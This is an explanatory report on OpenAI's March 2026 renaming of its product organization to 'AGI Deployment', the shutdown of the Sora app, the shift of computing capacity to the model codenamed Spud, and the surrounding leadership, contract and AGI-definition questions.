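# OpenAI's "AGI Deployment" renaming and the shift of computing capacity to Spud, March 2026

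## OpenAI's products, people and computing capacity before March 2026

On 24 March 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, told employees that OpenAI would rename its product organization "AGI Deployment". He also said that a model codenamed Spud had finished the first stage of its training and that OpenAI would close its video app, Sora. The Information first reported the news, and The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*, attributes the closure to a need to free computing capacity for Spud and other priorities. The new name drew attention because OpenAI had until then spoken mainly as a goal of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which means AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work. Sora's closure also drew attention, because the app was famous and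 only six months old and because Disney then dropped a planned $1 billion investment in OpenAI.

### Computing capacity and what uses it

"Compute" is the industry's word for computing capacity, meaning the processors on which a company trains and runs its AI models. Most of them are GPUs (graphics processing units), chips originally designed for drawing images. They suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. AI companies install them in data centers by the tens of thousands and often measure the total by the electricity it draws, in gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

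Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a model. The model works through a very large body of data, much of it text, predicting each fragment from the ones before it. Software compares each prediction with the real fragment and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. A run can occupy a large block of GPUs for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but follows instructions poorly.

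Post-training turns that base model into something a customer can use. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as programming problems, and the software reinforces whatever led to the successful attempts. Spud still needed this work on 24 March, so "finished pretraining" did not mean that OpenAI had a product ready to release.

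Inference is the running of a trained model to answer requests, and every ChatGPT reply and Sora clip requires it. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as a product has users. The computing capacity it needs grows with the number of users and the difficulty of their requests.

All of this work can run on the same kind of chip, so a video app and an unreleased language model could compete for capacity. OpenAI (2026), announcing a funding round on 31 March, stated that its training machines and most of its inference ran on GPUs from the chipmaker Nvidia. The machines are not fully interchangeable, because pretraining needs thousands of chips with very fast connections between them, while a single chatbot reply needs only a few chips. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, described OpenAI as training its leading models on premium hardware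 and serving high-volume work on cheaper machines. Closing an app therefore does not necessarily give the training team as many useful GPUs as the app used. It can also help training indirectly, if the freed machines take over ChatGPT traffic and better ones become available.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, called compute "the scarcest resource in AI." By her figures, OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Annualized revenue in those years was $2 billion, $6 billion and more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Friar concluded that more capacity would have brought customers and revenue faster, a view she had an obvious reason to prefer because she was raising money for data centers. The figures fit her conclusion, but they would look much the same if revenue growth had driven the growth in capacity, since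 a company with rising sales also rents more machines.

OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on 27 February, announced that the company would use 3 gigawatts of capacity for inference and 2 for training on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of systems. The combined 5 gigawatts is more than two and a half times OpenAI's total capacity in 2025. But securing such capacity takes commitments made years ahead, as Friar acknowledged, and a deal signed in February could do little for a model in training that March, so in the short run extra capacity for one project had to come largely from others.

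OpenAI had made that kind of choice before. In an interview after Sora closed, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI and Disney Are Still in Talks About Collaborating*, Altman recalled that the company once shut down projects that were going well, including robotics, to concentrate its compute and researchers on GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. Reallocation in the period before March 2026 seems to have been less orderly. Former OpenAI employees told The Wall Street Journal that capacity moved unpredictably between teams, according to Quartz's *OpenAI is refocusing on coding tools and enterprise customers*.

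### How Altman and Simo divided the company

The organization Altman renamed was less than a year old. On 7 May 2025 he told staff that Fidji Simo would join as "CEO of Applications" and report directly to him. Simo was then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart and had sat on OpenAI's board for a year. She had earlier built Facebook's advertising business and run the Facebook app. In the message, which OpenAI (2025) published the same day, Altman wrote that OpenAI had grown from a research lab into a global product company and then into an infrastructure company as well, and that each of these could be a large company by itself.

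Altman was blunter with reporters that summer. *The power shift inside OpenAI*, which The Verge published in August 2025, quotes him as saying, "I can't run four companies. It's an open question if I can run one."

Applications brought together existing business and operational teams, which Altman described as "responsible for how our research reaches and benefits the world". Altman kept Research, Compute and Safety Systems as direct reports and said he would continue to oversee all the pillars of the company, including Applications. The Information reported that Altman had told people he did not want to run all of OpenAI for much longer (cited in Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*).

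The Verge's August article set out the expected reporting lines, which were not yet final. Altman was to manage president Greg Brockman, who oversaw the building of data centers; chief research officer Mark Chen; chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; safety head Johannes Heidecke; and Peter Welinder, who ran consumer hardware. Simo was to manage chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, product chief Kevin Weil, and Friar. Applications covered more than products, although the press often called it a product organization. Cannes Lions' *Fidji Simo*, a biography on the advertising festival's website, lists sales, finance, marketing, legal and personnel alongside product development and engineering. According to Fortune (2025), Simo managed everything outside Altman's research and computing infrastructure.

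Simo started on 18 August 2025, leading "at least one-third of the company" (Field, 2025, *Instacart’s former CEO is taking the reins of a big chunk*). By March 2026 Business Insider put the share at nearly two-thirds, in a profile excerpted in Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026). The two outlets may not have counted the same thing, but other accounts also describe a growing job. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI*, credited Simo with bringing advertising into ChatGPT, introducing ChatGPT Health and starting work on a "superapp", a planned desktop program combining several OpenAI products.

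It is harder to judge how much independence this gave Simo. She told Business Insider that the title of CEO was meant to let her run her part "with autonomy". She said Altman deferred to her when he had no strong view, and they argued it out when he did. The technology blog Daring Fireball was suspicious of any company with two chief executives and doubted that Simo was Altman's equal. The reporting lines support that doubt, because Simo answered to Altman, who also controlled the compute on which all her products ran.

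Not all of OpenAI's products were under Simo. In September 2025 Vijaye Raji became chief technology officer of Applications, reporting to Simo and in charge of engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025). But the group behind Sora, the consumer app that was the best-known product cut in March 2026, worked inside the research organization, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Quartz.

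### The main products of early 2026

OpenAI's most capable public model in March 2026 was GPT-5.4. The company sold access to its models in several forms:

- ChatGPT, the general-purpose chatbot, had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers at the end of February.
- Codex is a coding agent, a system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Its weekly users rose from 1.6 million in late February to more than 2 million a month later.
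- Atlas is a web browser with ChatGPT built into it.
- Sora was the name both of OpenAI's video-generation models and of the app built on them in September 2025, which joined a video generator to a feed resembling TikTok's.
- The API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to OpenAI's models for a fee that depends on use. By late March it handled more than 15 billion tokens, or fragments of words, every minute.

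A newer platform called Frontier let large organizations build and manage AI "coworkers". All these products used inference capacity, but they brought in very different amounts of revenue. Businesses supplied more than 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue by the end of March, and the company expected business revenue to match consumer revenue by the end of the year. Advertising in ChatGPT was still a pilot, though it had reached $100 million in annualized revenue in under six weeks.

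### Investors, a planned listing and Anthropic

The February announcement that mentioned Vera Rubin was mainly about a $110 billion funding round, which valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment. Amazon committed $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each. The round had grown to $122 billion by the time it closed on 31 March, valuing OpenAI at $852 billion including the new investment.

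OpenAI would receive $35 billion of Amazon's share only if it listed on the stock market or reached a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). The milestone was reportedly AGI by the end of 2028, according to The Stack's *OpenAI*. If so, AGI was a condition in a financing agreement when Altman added the term to a department's name.

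The Wall Street Journal reported in January that OpenAI had begun informal talks with Wall Street banks and hired finance executives with the aim of going public in the fourth quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026) noted in response, in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance*, that OpenAI did not expect a profit until 2030 and had reportedly committed to $1.4 trillion of data center spending by 2033. In March, an unnamed source told CNBC that the fourth quarter was still possible but that the date could change, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications*.

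OpenAI was projecting more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, a person familiar with the matter told Fortune (2026). HSBC, whose projection Nolan cites, expected at most $213 billion and a funding gap of $207 billion by the same year. Both revenue projections are around ten times OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of March 2026, when it was taking in about $2 billion a month. Needing to grow that much gave OpenAI good reason to ask which products return the most for each GPU they use.

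Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was part of the reason for the hurry. It was also moving toward a listing and had told investors that it might break even in 2028. On 12 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced $30 billion of new investment at a valuation of $380 billion. It reported run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $14 billion and said this had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) repeated these figures, which come from the company. OpenAI's revenue was still larger but had been growing more slowly, roughly tripling each year.

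Anthropic also had a different kind of business from OpenAI, which had far more users, most of whom paid nothing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent and a competitor to Codex, had become generally available in May 2025 and already had a revenue run-rate above $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of 2026. Business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled in the same few weeks, and more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic.

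On 1 December 2025, after rivals released new models, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization, according to press reports summarized in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). By March 2026, OpenAI leaders' concern about competitors had shifted to coding and business customers. At the company-wide meeting where Simo warned against "side quests", she called Anthropic's gains a "wake-up call".

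Altman admitted to TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI had fallen behind its own hopes on the direction of its products and "specifically on pretraining", in an interview quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). He was speaking in hindsight and explaining a change of course already made, but his account suggests why a finished pretraining run was worth announcing to the whole staff.

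## What Altman told staff on 24 March 2026

The changes Altman announced on 24 March had been coming for about two weeks. Simo, then CEO of Applications, had told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI was doing too many things at once and that its leaders were deciding what to drop. The Wall Street Journal reported this on Monday 16 March, and The Information dated the meeting to the week before. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) put it a week later, which is hard to reconcile with the Journal's date.

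### Simo's meeting and the superapp

Simo warned that OpenAI must not "miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests", according to the Journal, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026). She wanted OpenAI to "nail productivity", above all for business customers. She called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said that OpenAI was "very much acting as if it's a code red", echoing the emergency Altman had declared in December. Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one* treated this as a renewed code red, though Simo's wording did not declare one.

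CNBC had a partial transcript of the same meeting. According to PYMNTS, it shows Simo saying that OpenAI would turn its customers into high-compute users by making ChatGPT "a productivity tool". Having an agent work on a spreadsheet for an hour uses far more inference capacity than asking for a recipe, so Simo's plan would increase OpenAI's need for capacity if it worked.

Simo's reported remarks do not include a list of the projects to be cut. She said that Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were still looking for areas to deprioritize and that staff would hear in the coming weeks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026), which was passing on the Journal's report and could not verify it. Tech Brew drew up its own list of candidates:

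- the Sora app
- the Atlas browser
- shopping in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already scaled back
- ChatGPT Health
- humanoid robots, with a question mark
- the consumer devices that OpenAI was developing with the designer Jony Ive
- a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT

Some of these were poor guesses. Simo had introduced ChatGPT Health herself, Altman quickly denied that the hardware project was in danger, and within days OpenAI had made Atlas part of its main plan. Even Sora did not appear to be ending, as The Decoder reported as late as 17 March that OpenAI intended to move Sora's video generation into ChatGPT.

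The superapp plan became public on Thursday 19 March. OpenAI confirmed to Reuters a Journal report that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its browser in one desktop program. "We realised we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks," Simo had written to employees. Stacks are the layers of software underneath a product. She said this had slowed OpenAI down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. The program would rely heavily on agents, which carry out tasks on the user's computer. Anthropic already offered its chatbot and two agents in a single desktop app.

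Simo also defended the change on X, writing that companies go through phases of exploring and refocusing. She argued that when a new bet such as Codex starts to work, "it's very important to double down on them and avoid distractions".

Reports differ on who was in charge of the superapp. Reuters, citing an OpenAI spokesperson, reported that president Greg Brockman would temporarily oversee the product overhaul and related organizational changes, while Simo led the sales team that would market the result. Quartz, also citing a spokeswoman, reported that Simo was leading the effort and Brockman was joining her to manage the restructuring. The Decoder's account is closer to Reuters's. If Reuters was right, OpenAI had put its most important product project under Brockman, at least temporarily, five days before Altman renamed Simo's organization.

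### How the memo became known

Altman sent staff a message on Tuesday 24 March. The Information calls it a memo, Bloomberg a note, and SiliconANGLE, following the Journal, an email. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) instead describes a staff meeting that day at which OpenAI disclosed the changes. There may well have been both a message and a meeting. Some members of the Sora team were surprised to hear the news on Tuesday morning, according to a Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026), although The Information found that people inside OpenAI had widely expected Sora to be the first side quest to be cut.

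OpenAI did not publish Altman's memo, although it had published his message about Simo's appointment in May 2025. The full text does not seem to have surfaced elsewhere. The company did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the memo, but it confirmed the end of Sora in a public post and through a spokesperson.

Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati wrote the fullest account, in The Information. Their article is behind a paywall, but Michael Parekh quoted it at length in a newsletter post, *AI*. Alex Heath spent part of the day at OpenAI's headquarters and published a separate account, *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026), in the newsletter Sources. Heath reports the same new placements for the safety and security teams and quotes two of the same phrases about Spud. Bloomberg's *OpenAI discontinues support for Sora, winds down Disney deal* (2026) gives a reason for moving those teams that neither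 of the other accounts mentions, so its reporters had probably seen the memo or spoken to someone who had. Axios and The Decoder credit The Information for what they report about Spud, so they don't independently confirm it.

These accounts quote about forty of Altman's own words and paraphrase the rest, and the paraphrase changes slightly as one outlet summarizes another. The Information reported that Altman told staff the team believes the new model "can really accelerate the economy". The Decoder repeated the prediction but left out that it was the team's belief.

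### The new name, Spud and Sora

Press accounts quote only the words "AGI Deployment" from the part of the memo about Simo's organization. The Information reported that Altman was renaming her product organization. Heath described a change of title, making Simo CEO of "AGI Deployment", and explained that as "essentially everything else", meaning everything except research, safety, security and building data centers. A Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, also includes the new title. None of these accounts mentions a team joining or leaving the organization that day, so the reported change was one of name.

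Altman said in the memo that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud, according to The Information. The article's opening paragraphs use a vaguer phrase, "initial development", which Axios repeated and which could suggest an early prototype. Post-training was still to come, and Altman expected a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". OpenAI later released it as GPT-5.5.

Altman added, "Things are moving faster than many of us expected." Without the surrounding sentences, the remark could refer to OpenAI's research, its competitors or both.

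Altman told staff in the memo that OpenAI would wind down every product that used its video models, according to the Journal's account in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says it’s pulling the plug on Sora* (2026). These were the Sora app, the version for developers and the planned video features in ChatGPT. In its public farewell post, reproduced in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026), OpenAI said goodbye only to the app, though it promised timelines for "the app and API".

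The researchers behind Sora were to stay. Altman wrote that they would "prioritize longer-term world simulation research especially as it pertains to robotics". This research aims to train models that predict how a physical environment will behave, so that robots can learn from the simulation. According to The Information, Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, posted a Slack message shortly after Altman's announcement. He praised the small product team, said that running the app at scale had made Sora's infrastructure more robust, and described the new goal as "automating the physical economy".

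### Where the freed capacity was to go

Spud's main training run was already over when Altman wrote to staff, while Sora was still online and OpenAI had not set a date for switching it off. OpenAI therefore cannot have closed the app in order to complete that run, though many retellings join the two pieces of news in a way that could suggest it did. UC Today's *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud*, for example, says that OpenAI gave up Sora to redirect compute "toward finishing Spud". The same article reports that pretraining was complete, so "finishing" makes sense there only if it refers to later work. It also gives 24 March as the day pretraining ended, but that is the day Altman announced it, and the run may have ended earlier.

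The Information reports Altman as saying that winding down the app and the API would free computing resources "to run Spud". It paraphrases him, so the verb "run" may be the reporters' own. Taken literally, running a model means inference after release. But post-training also involves a lot of running, because each task a model attempts in reinforcement learning uses processors much as a customer's request does. Capacity freed in the spring could have served either purpose, and it is unclear from the report which one Altman meant.

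The Decoder's summary says the capacity would go to Spud "and other priorities". Its only stated source is The Information, so the last three words are weak evidence of what Altman wrote, though they are plausible. Bloomberg reported that Altman's note named AI agents alongside Spud as the company's focus. Heath wrote that chips producing Sora clips were unavailable for Codex and OpenAI's business products, but he did not attribute this to the memo. The safest reading is that OpenAI meant to use the capacity for Spud after pretraining, and perhaps also for its agents and business products.

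### Safety, security and Altman's own job

Altman also gave up direct oversight of two teams. The safety team, which works on how OpenAI's models behave and what harm they could do, moved into the research organization under Chen. The security team, which protects the company's systems from intruders and thieves, moved into what The Information calls the "scaling" organization, under Brockman. According to Bloomberg's report on the memo, the moves were meant to integrate safety and security work better into model development and to give Altman more time for fundraising and infrastructure.

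The reports do not show whether integration or freeing Altman's time was the main reason. Altman could have pursued integration while both teams still reported directly to him, so that aim alone does not explain the change. If he mainly needed the time, somebody had to take the teams over, and Chen and Brockman were the obvious people. Either way, the safety team now answered to the executive whose researchers build the models it examines, and its concerns had to pass through one more level of management before reaching the chief executive.

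The table shows the reporting lines before and after the memo. The earlier lines for Chen and Brockman are as The Verge described them in August 2025.

| Area | Before 24 March 2026 | After the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Products and business operations | "Applications", led by Simo, who reported to Altman | "AGI Deployment", led by Simo; no reported change in her boss |
| Safety | Reported to Altman | Reports to Chen, in research |
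| Security | Reported to Altman | Reports to Brockman, in scaling |
| Research | Led by Chen, who reported to Altman | No reported change |
| Data centers | Led by Brockman, who reported to Altman | No reported change for Brockman, but Altman to spend more time on them |

Altman told staff that he would now concentrate on capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". His role was narrower than the one he had set out ten months earlier, when he kept research, compute and safety for himself. Safety had now gone to Chen, and of the three areas only compute got more of Altman's attention.

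The reports do not explain what Altman meant by "supply chains". The Information noted that OpenAI was designing its own AI chips and had discussed deals for its own data centers and power sources, but had recently turned more toward renting cloud servers. Altman might have meant any of these. The reports also do not explain how he and Brockman would divide the work, although Quartz had described Brockman only days earlier as the person responsible for OpenAI's computing. Brockman was now also responsible for the security team and, temporarily, for the overhaul of the company's main product.

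## What the name "AGI Deployment" meant

The renaming changed Fidji Simo's title from CEO of Applications to CEO of AGI Deployment, and no press account describes an accompanying change in staff, budget or responsibilities. The Information, as quoted by Parekh, reported that Altman was renaming the organization Simo already ran, although The Decoder's *OpenAI reshuffles leadership as health issues force key executives to step back* called the division "newly created". Field (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence*, wrote that Simo had been CEO of applications "until recently".

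### What the renamed organization did

Simo wrote to staff on 3 April, ten days after Altman's memo, with "three updates in the AGI Deployment org". She was about to go on medical leave and had to say who would look after each part of her job, so her message, which Field printed in full, is the best available list of the renamed organization's parts. The organization included product, the commercial teams, marketing and work with governments, much the same areas as Applications.

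Some work did leave Simo's organization that day. Brad Lightcap stepped down as chief operating officer to run special projects under Altman, and his work with governments moved to the strategy team. Simo attributed these moves to Lightcap's decision to change jobs and did not connect them with the new name. One of Lightcap's projects was "DeployCo". Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* describes a joint venture with private equity firms to distribute OpenAI's technology, and this was apparently DeployCo. If so, a deployment project left AGI Deployment within two weeks of the renaming.

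Simo's message mentions AGI only in the organization's name. The day before she sent it, OpenAI announced its purchase of TBPN, a technology talk show. Fortune (2026) lists the purchase among the things Simo had overseen.

"Deployment" was a reasonable word for all this, though "AGI" was puzzling. In May 2025 Altman had defined Applications as the group responsible for how OpenAI's research reached the world, which AI companies usually call deployment. OpenAI also had a policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively stronger systems so that society can adjust to each one. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated that policy a month after the renaming.

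### OpenAI's definition of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Information, explaining the new name, defined AGI more simply as "AI that's roughly on par with humans".

The Charter's definition is stricter. A system that prepared tax returns, wrote software and answered customers about as well as the people who now do those jobs might satisfy The Information's phrase. It would not meet the Charter's definition, which requires it to do better than people. It would also fall short if someone had to check every step, because the Charter requires a high degree of autonomy.

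Even so, the Charter does not specify whether the humans in the comparison are average workers or experts, or whether "work" includes nursing and bricklaying, which no desktop program can do. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser phrase, systems "generally smarter than humans". Journalists have also changed the definition when paraphrasing it. Fortune (2025) restricted it to cognitive tasks and accepted performance only as good as a human's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gave it as "all economically valuable work", which is far more demanding than "most".

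The Charter also contains a phrase close to the new name, in OpenAI's promise to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. Altman may have had this promise in mind, but none of his reported remarks refer to it.

### Whether the name had legal force

The Charter's loose definition of AGI is awkward to use in a contract, and AGI had been part of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft, its largest early investor, since 2019. Willison (2026) traces the wording over the years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". According to a report by The Information that Willison cites, the companies' 2023 agreement said OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total, regardless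 of how the systems' abilities compared with people's.

Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, Fortune reported that month. A declaration might have let OpenAI end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make one too early. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. The announcement does not specify the panel's members, how the companies would choose them or what definition of AGI the panel would apply.

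These terms were in force when Altman renamed Simo's organization. On 27 February 2026, less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI and Microsoft had jointly stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. They amended the agreement on 27 April, about a month after the renaming. The table compares the October terms with those OpenAI (2026) published in April.

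| Subject | Agreement of October 2025 | Amendment of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI declares it; an expert panel must verify it | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue through 2030 whatever the technology does, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Run through 2032 and cover models made after AGI; exclusivity lasts until AGI | Run through 2032 but are no longer exclusive |
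| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | End when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud services that may sell the API | Only Microsoft's Azure until AGI | Any provider |

Renaming a department in a message to staff could not set any of this in motion, because the October agreement required OpenAI to declare AGI and the panel then to verify it. There is no report that OpenAI declared AGI to Microsoft that spring or that a panel considered the question. The April amendment is further evidence that neither happened. If a panel had verified AGI in March, OpenAI's revenue-share payments would have ended, and the company would have had little reason to agree a month later to continue them through 2030.

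A real declaration of AGI could also have freed OpenAI from those payments and from Azure's exclusive right to sell the API, but only if OpenAI went through the formal process. Hinting at AGI in a job title would have alarmed Microsoft without bringing OpenAI either benefit.

The April wording makes payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from this that the AGI clause was dead. So did the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI published only a summary of the amendment. The summary does not mention the research rights that had also depended on the panel, so part of the old arrangement could survive in the full text. But Brockman told reporters in September that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

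Brockman was probably talking only about Microsoft, since AGI could reportedly also trigger the conditional part of Amazon's investment that Bloomberg described. That contract is not public, so it is unclear who would decide whether OpenAI had met the condition. Amazon seems very unlikely to have released $35 billion because OpenAI renamed a department.

### Had OpenAI reached AGI?

The name had no legal force, and Brockman's comments a week later make it very unlikely that it was even an informal claim that AGI had arrived. On 1 April the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that AGI already existed, and printed the exchange in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. Brockman replied that people define AGI differently and that many would apply the word to current systems. He said those systems were superhuman at tasks such as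 writing code but still struggled with some very basic things that people can do. When Kantrowitz suggested that OpenAI was therefore not there yet, Brockman put his own estimate at "70-80% there".

Brockman gave no scale for the percentage, and he had just described where to draw the line for AGI as more of a "vibe" than science. He added that he would have called the same systems AGI if someone had shown them to him five years earlier, but he did not think OpenAI had reached AGI by his own definition. He was speaking as OpenAI's president and was already overseeing the superapp.

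OpenAI's later statements fit this too. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of the company's three current goals. It also described a "transition to the post-AGI world" as something still to navigate.

Brockman went further on 3 September, the day OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. He closed a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When reporters asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Android Authority noted that he did not make the claim in the company's name. OpenAI had by then used "AGI" in Simo's title for months, but Brockman presented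 AGI's arrival as news about Astra.

### Was the product group preparing for AGI?

More modestly, Altman may have thought AGI was close and wanted the product organization to get ready to release it. OpenAI's leaders talked as if it was close. Brockman told Kantrowitz it was "extremely clear" that AGI would come within a couple of years. By AGI he meant AI that could handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. That is easier to reach than the Charter's AGI if the Charter's "work" includes manual labor.

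Brockman was just as confident about the route to AGI. Researchers had long argued over how far models trained mainly on text could go and whether they could form a real conception of how the world works, but he considered the matter settled. He said of text models, "it is going to go to AGI". His evidence was that OpenAI had "line of sight" to much better models that year, and that one of its models had solved a physicist's long-standing problem in 12 hours. This suggests rapid progress but does not show that the same approach will overcome the weaknesses he admitted.

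OpenAI's actions showed much less sign of preparation. One might expect a group preparing to release AGI to set up a team to plan the release, or to publish a test for when to hold a system back, but no report describes either. Altman also moved the safety team into research that day, not into Simo's organization. AGI Deployment's known work was the superapp, advertising and sales to businesses, all of which would have made sense even if Altman had expected AGI to take another ten years.

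Brockman's interview does suggest a weaker sense in which the group was working toward AGI. He said that OpenAI was moving beyond benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, and now needed feedback from people using its systems for real work to develop them further. On that view, deployment is part of how OpenAI builds AGI, and Simo's organization did not have to wait for a finished system. In September, according to Forlini, Brockman told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had once expected a single big moment. If AGI comes gradually, a company can say it is deploying AGI without naming the day it arrived, which also makes the claim hard to test.

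### Did the name refer to one general model?

The name could also have referred to the "general" in artificial general intelligence. OpenAI was replacing its separate apps with one program built on one family of models, so the plural "Applications" was becoming a poor description of the plan. A week after the renaming, OpenAI called the planned program a "unified AI superapp", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Explosive Growth Fuels Record-Breaking $122B Investment Round*.

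Brockman himself linked the superapp to AGI, telling Kantrowitz that it would let people experience "the power of AGI — the generality". Chat would become "your personal AGI", an assistant that knew a lot about its user and acted in their interest. Codex would grow from a tool for programmers into one for anyone who wanted a computer to do something.

Brockman cared less about the visible app than about the software behind it. Each OpenAI product needs a harness, which gives a model context, connects it to tools and carries out its actions. OpenAI had built several slightly different harnesses and was merging them into one. A small plugin could then adapt it to finance or legal work, though Brockman expected the general version to be enough for most people.

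He described the models similarly, saying that speech, text and image generation all belonged to the GPT series and that "it's all one model", which OpenAI adjusted slightly for each use. Sora, OpenAI's best-known product outside that series, used video models from a different branch of research. By the end of March, OpenAI was describing its products as one general system and closing those built on the Sora models. It kept image generation in ChatGPT because that used the GPT architecture.

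Reuters gave a similar explanation in July, when it reported that Simo was stepping down. The Standard's *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave*, which carries a version of the Reuters story, says that Simo's title changed "to reflect that shift" toward a single superapp. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Executive Fidji Simo Steps Down For Health Reasons*, which also draws on Reuters, says the shift included a focus on robotics and on building AGI. Neither article attributes the explanation to anyone at OpenAI, so the reporters may have inferred it from the same events.

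OpenAI's actions support this reading best, but it requires a weak sense of "AGI", because one model can serve every product without outperforming people at most valuable work. The idea was also not entirely new in March, since OpenAI had long sold the same GPT models through both ChatGPT and the API. And a plan to merge some apps does not by itself explain why Altman chose such a loaded term. If the memo gave a reason, the press did not report it.

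OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity may be enough to explain the choice. Brockman, speaking to Kantrowitz, shortened the mission to "delivering AGI to the world". Simo's organization was the part of OpenAI that delivered products, so Altman could have named it after the mission without meaning to say how close AGI was. He does not seem to have been eager to use the term everywhere. His *Our principles* mentions AGI only twice, and he called the company's goal "truly general AI" instead.

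## Why OpenAI moved computing capacity between projects

OpenAI's executives explained the transfer of computing capacity much more fully than they explained the new name. Within about ten days of the memo, Altman and president Greg Brockman had both given interviews about the transfer, and both said OpenAI had too few chips for everything it wanted to do.

### How OpenAI divides its processors

OpenAI owns almost none of the chips it uses. It rents them from cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, reportedly on mostly long contracts, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. On any given day, OpenAI's supply of chips and most of its rent are close to fixed. Closing a product saves little money at first, but it lets OpenAI use chips it is already paying for on something else.

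Serving existing users is the most urgent use of those chips. If ChatGPT runs short of processors at a busy hour, replies slow down or fail, so inference needs a minimum capacity that rises with traffic. A new product needs capacity in reserve because nobody knows how many people will try it in the first week. Research can wait, so managers can easily take chips from it in a hurry, but a long delay means a later or weaker model. Managers can also free capacity by capping how much users may generate or by closing a product.

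Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, decide who gets chips within research. In the podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every month or two they go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one and rank them all. The ranking guides how much compute each project receives. Chen said the hardest decisions were about projects that OpenAI "just can't fund right now", and that people were very creative in seeking backroom deals for GPUs. The Sora group belonged to the research organization, so its training work was presumably on the list. Altman, who controlled the compute for both research and Sora's users, was responsible for choosing between them.

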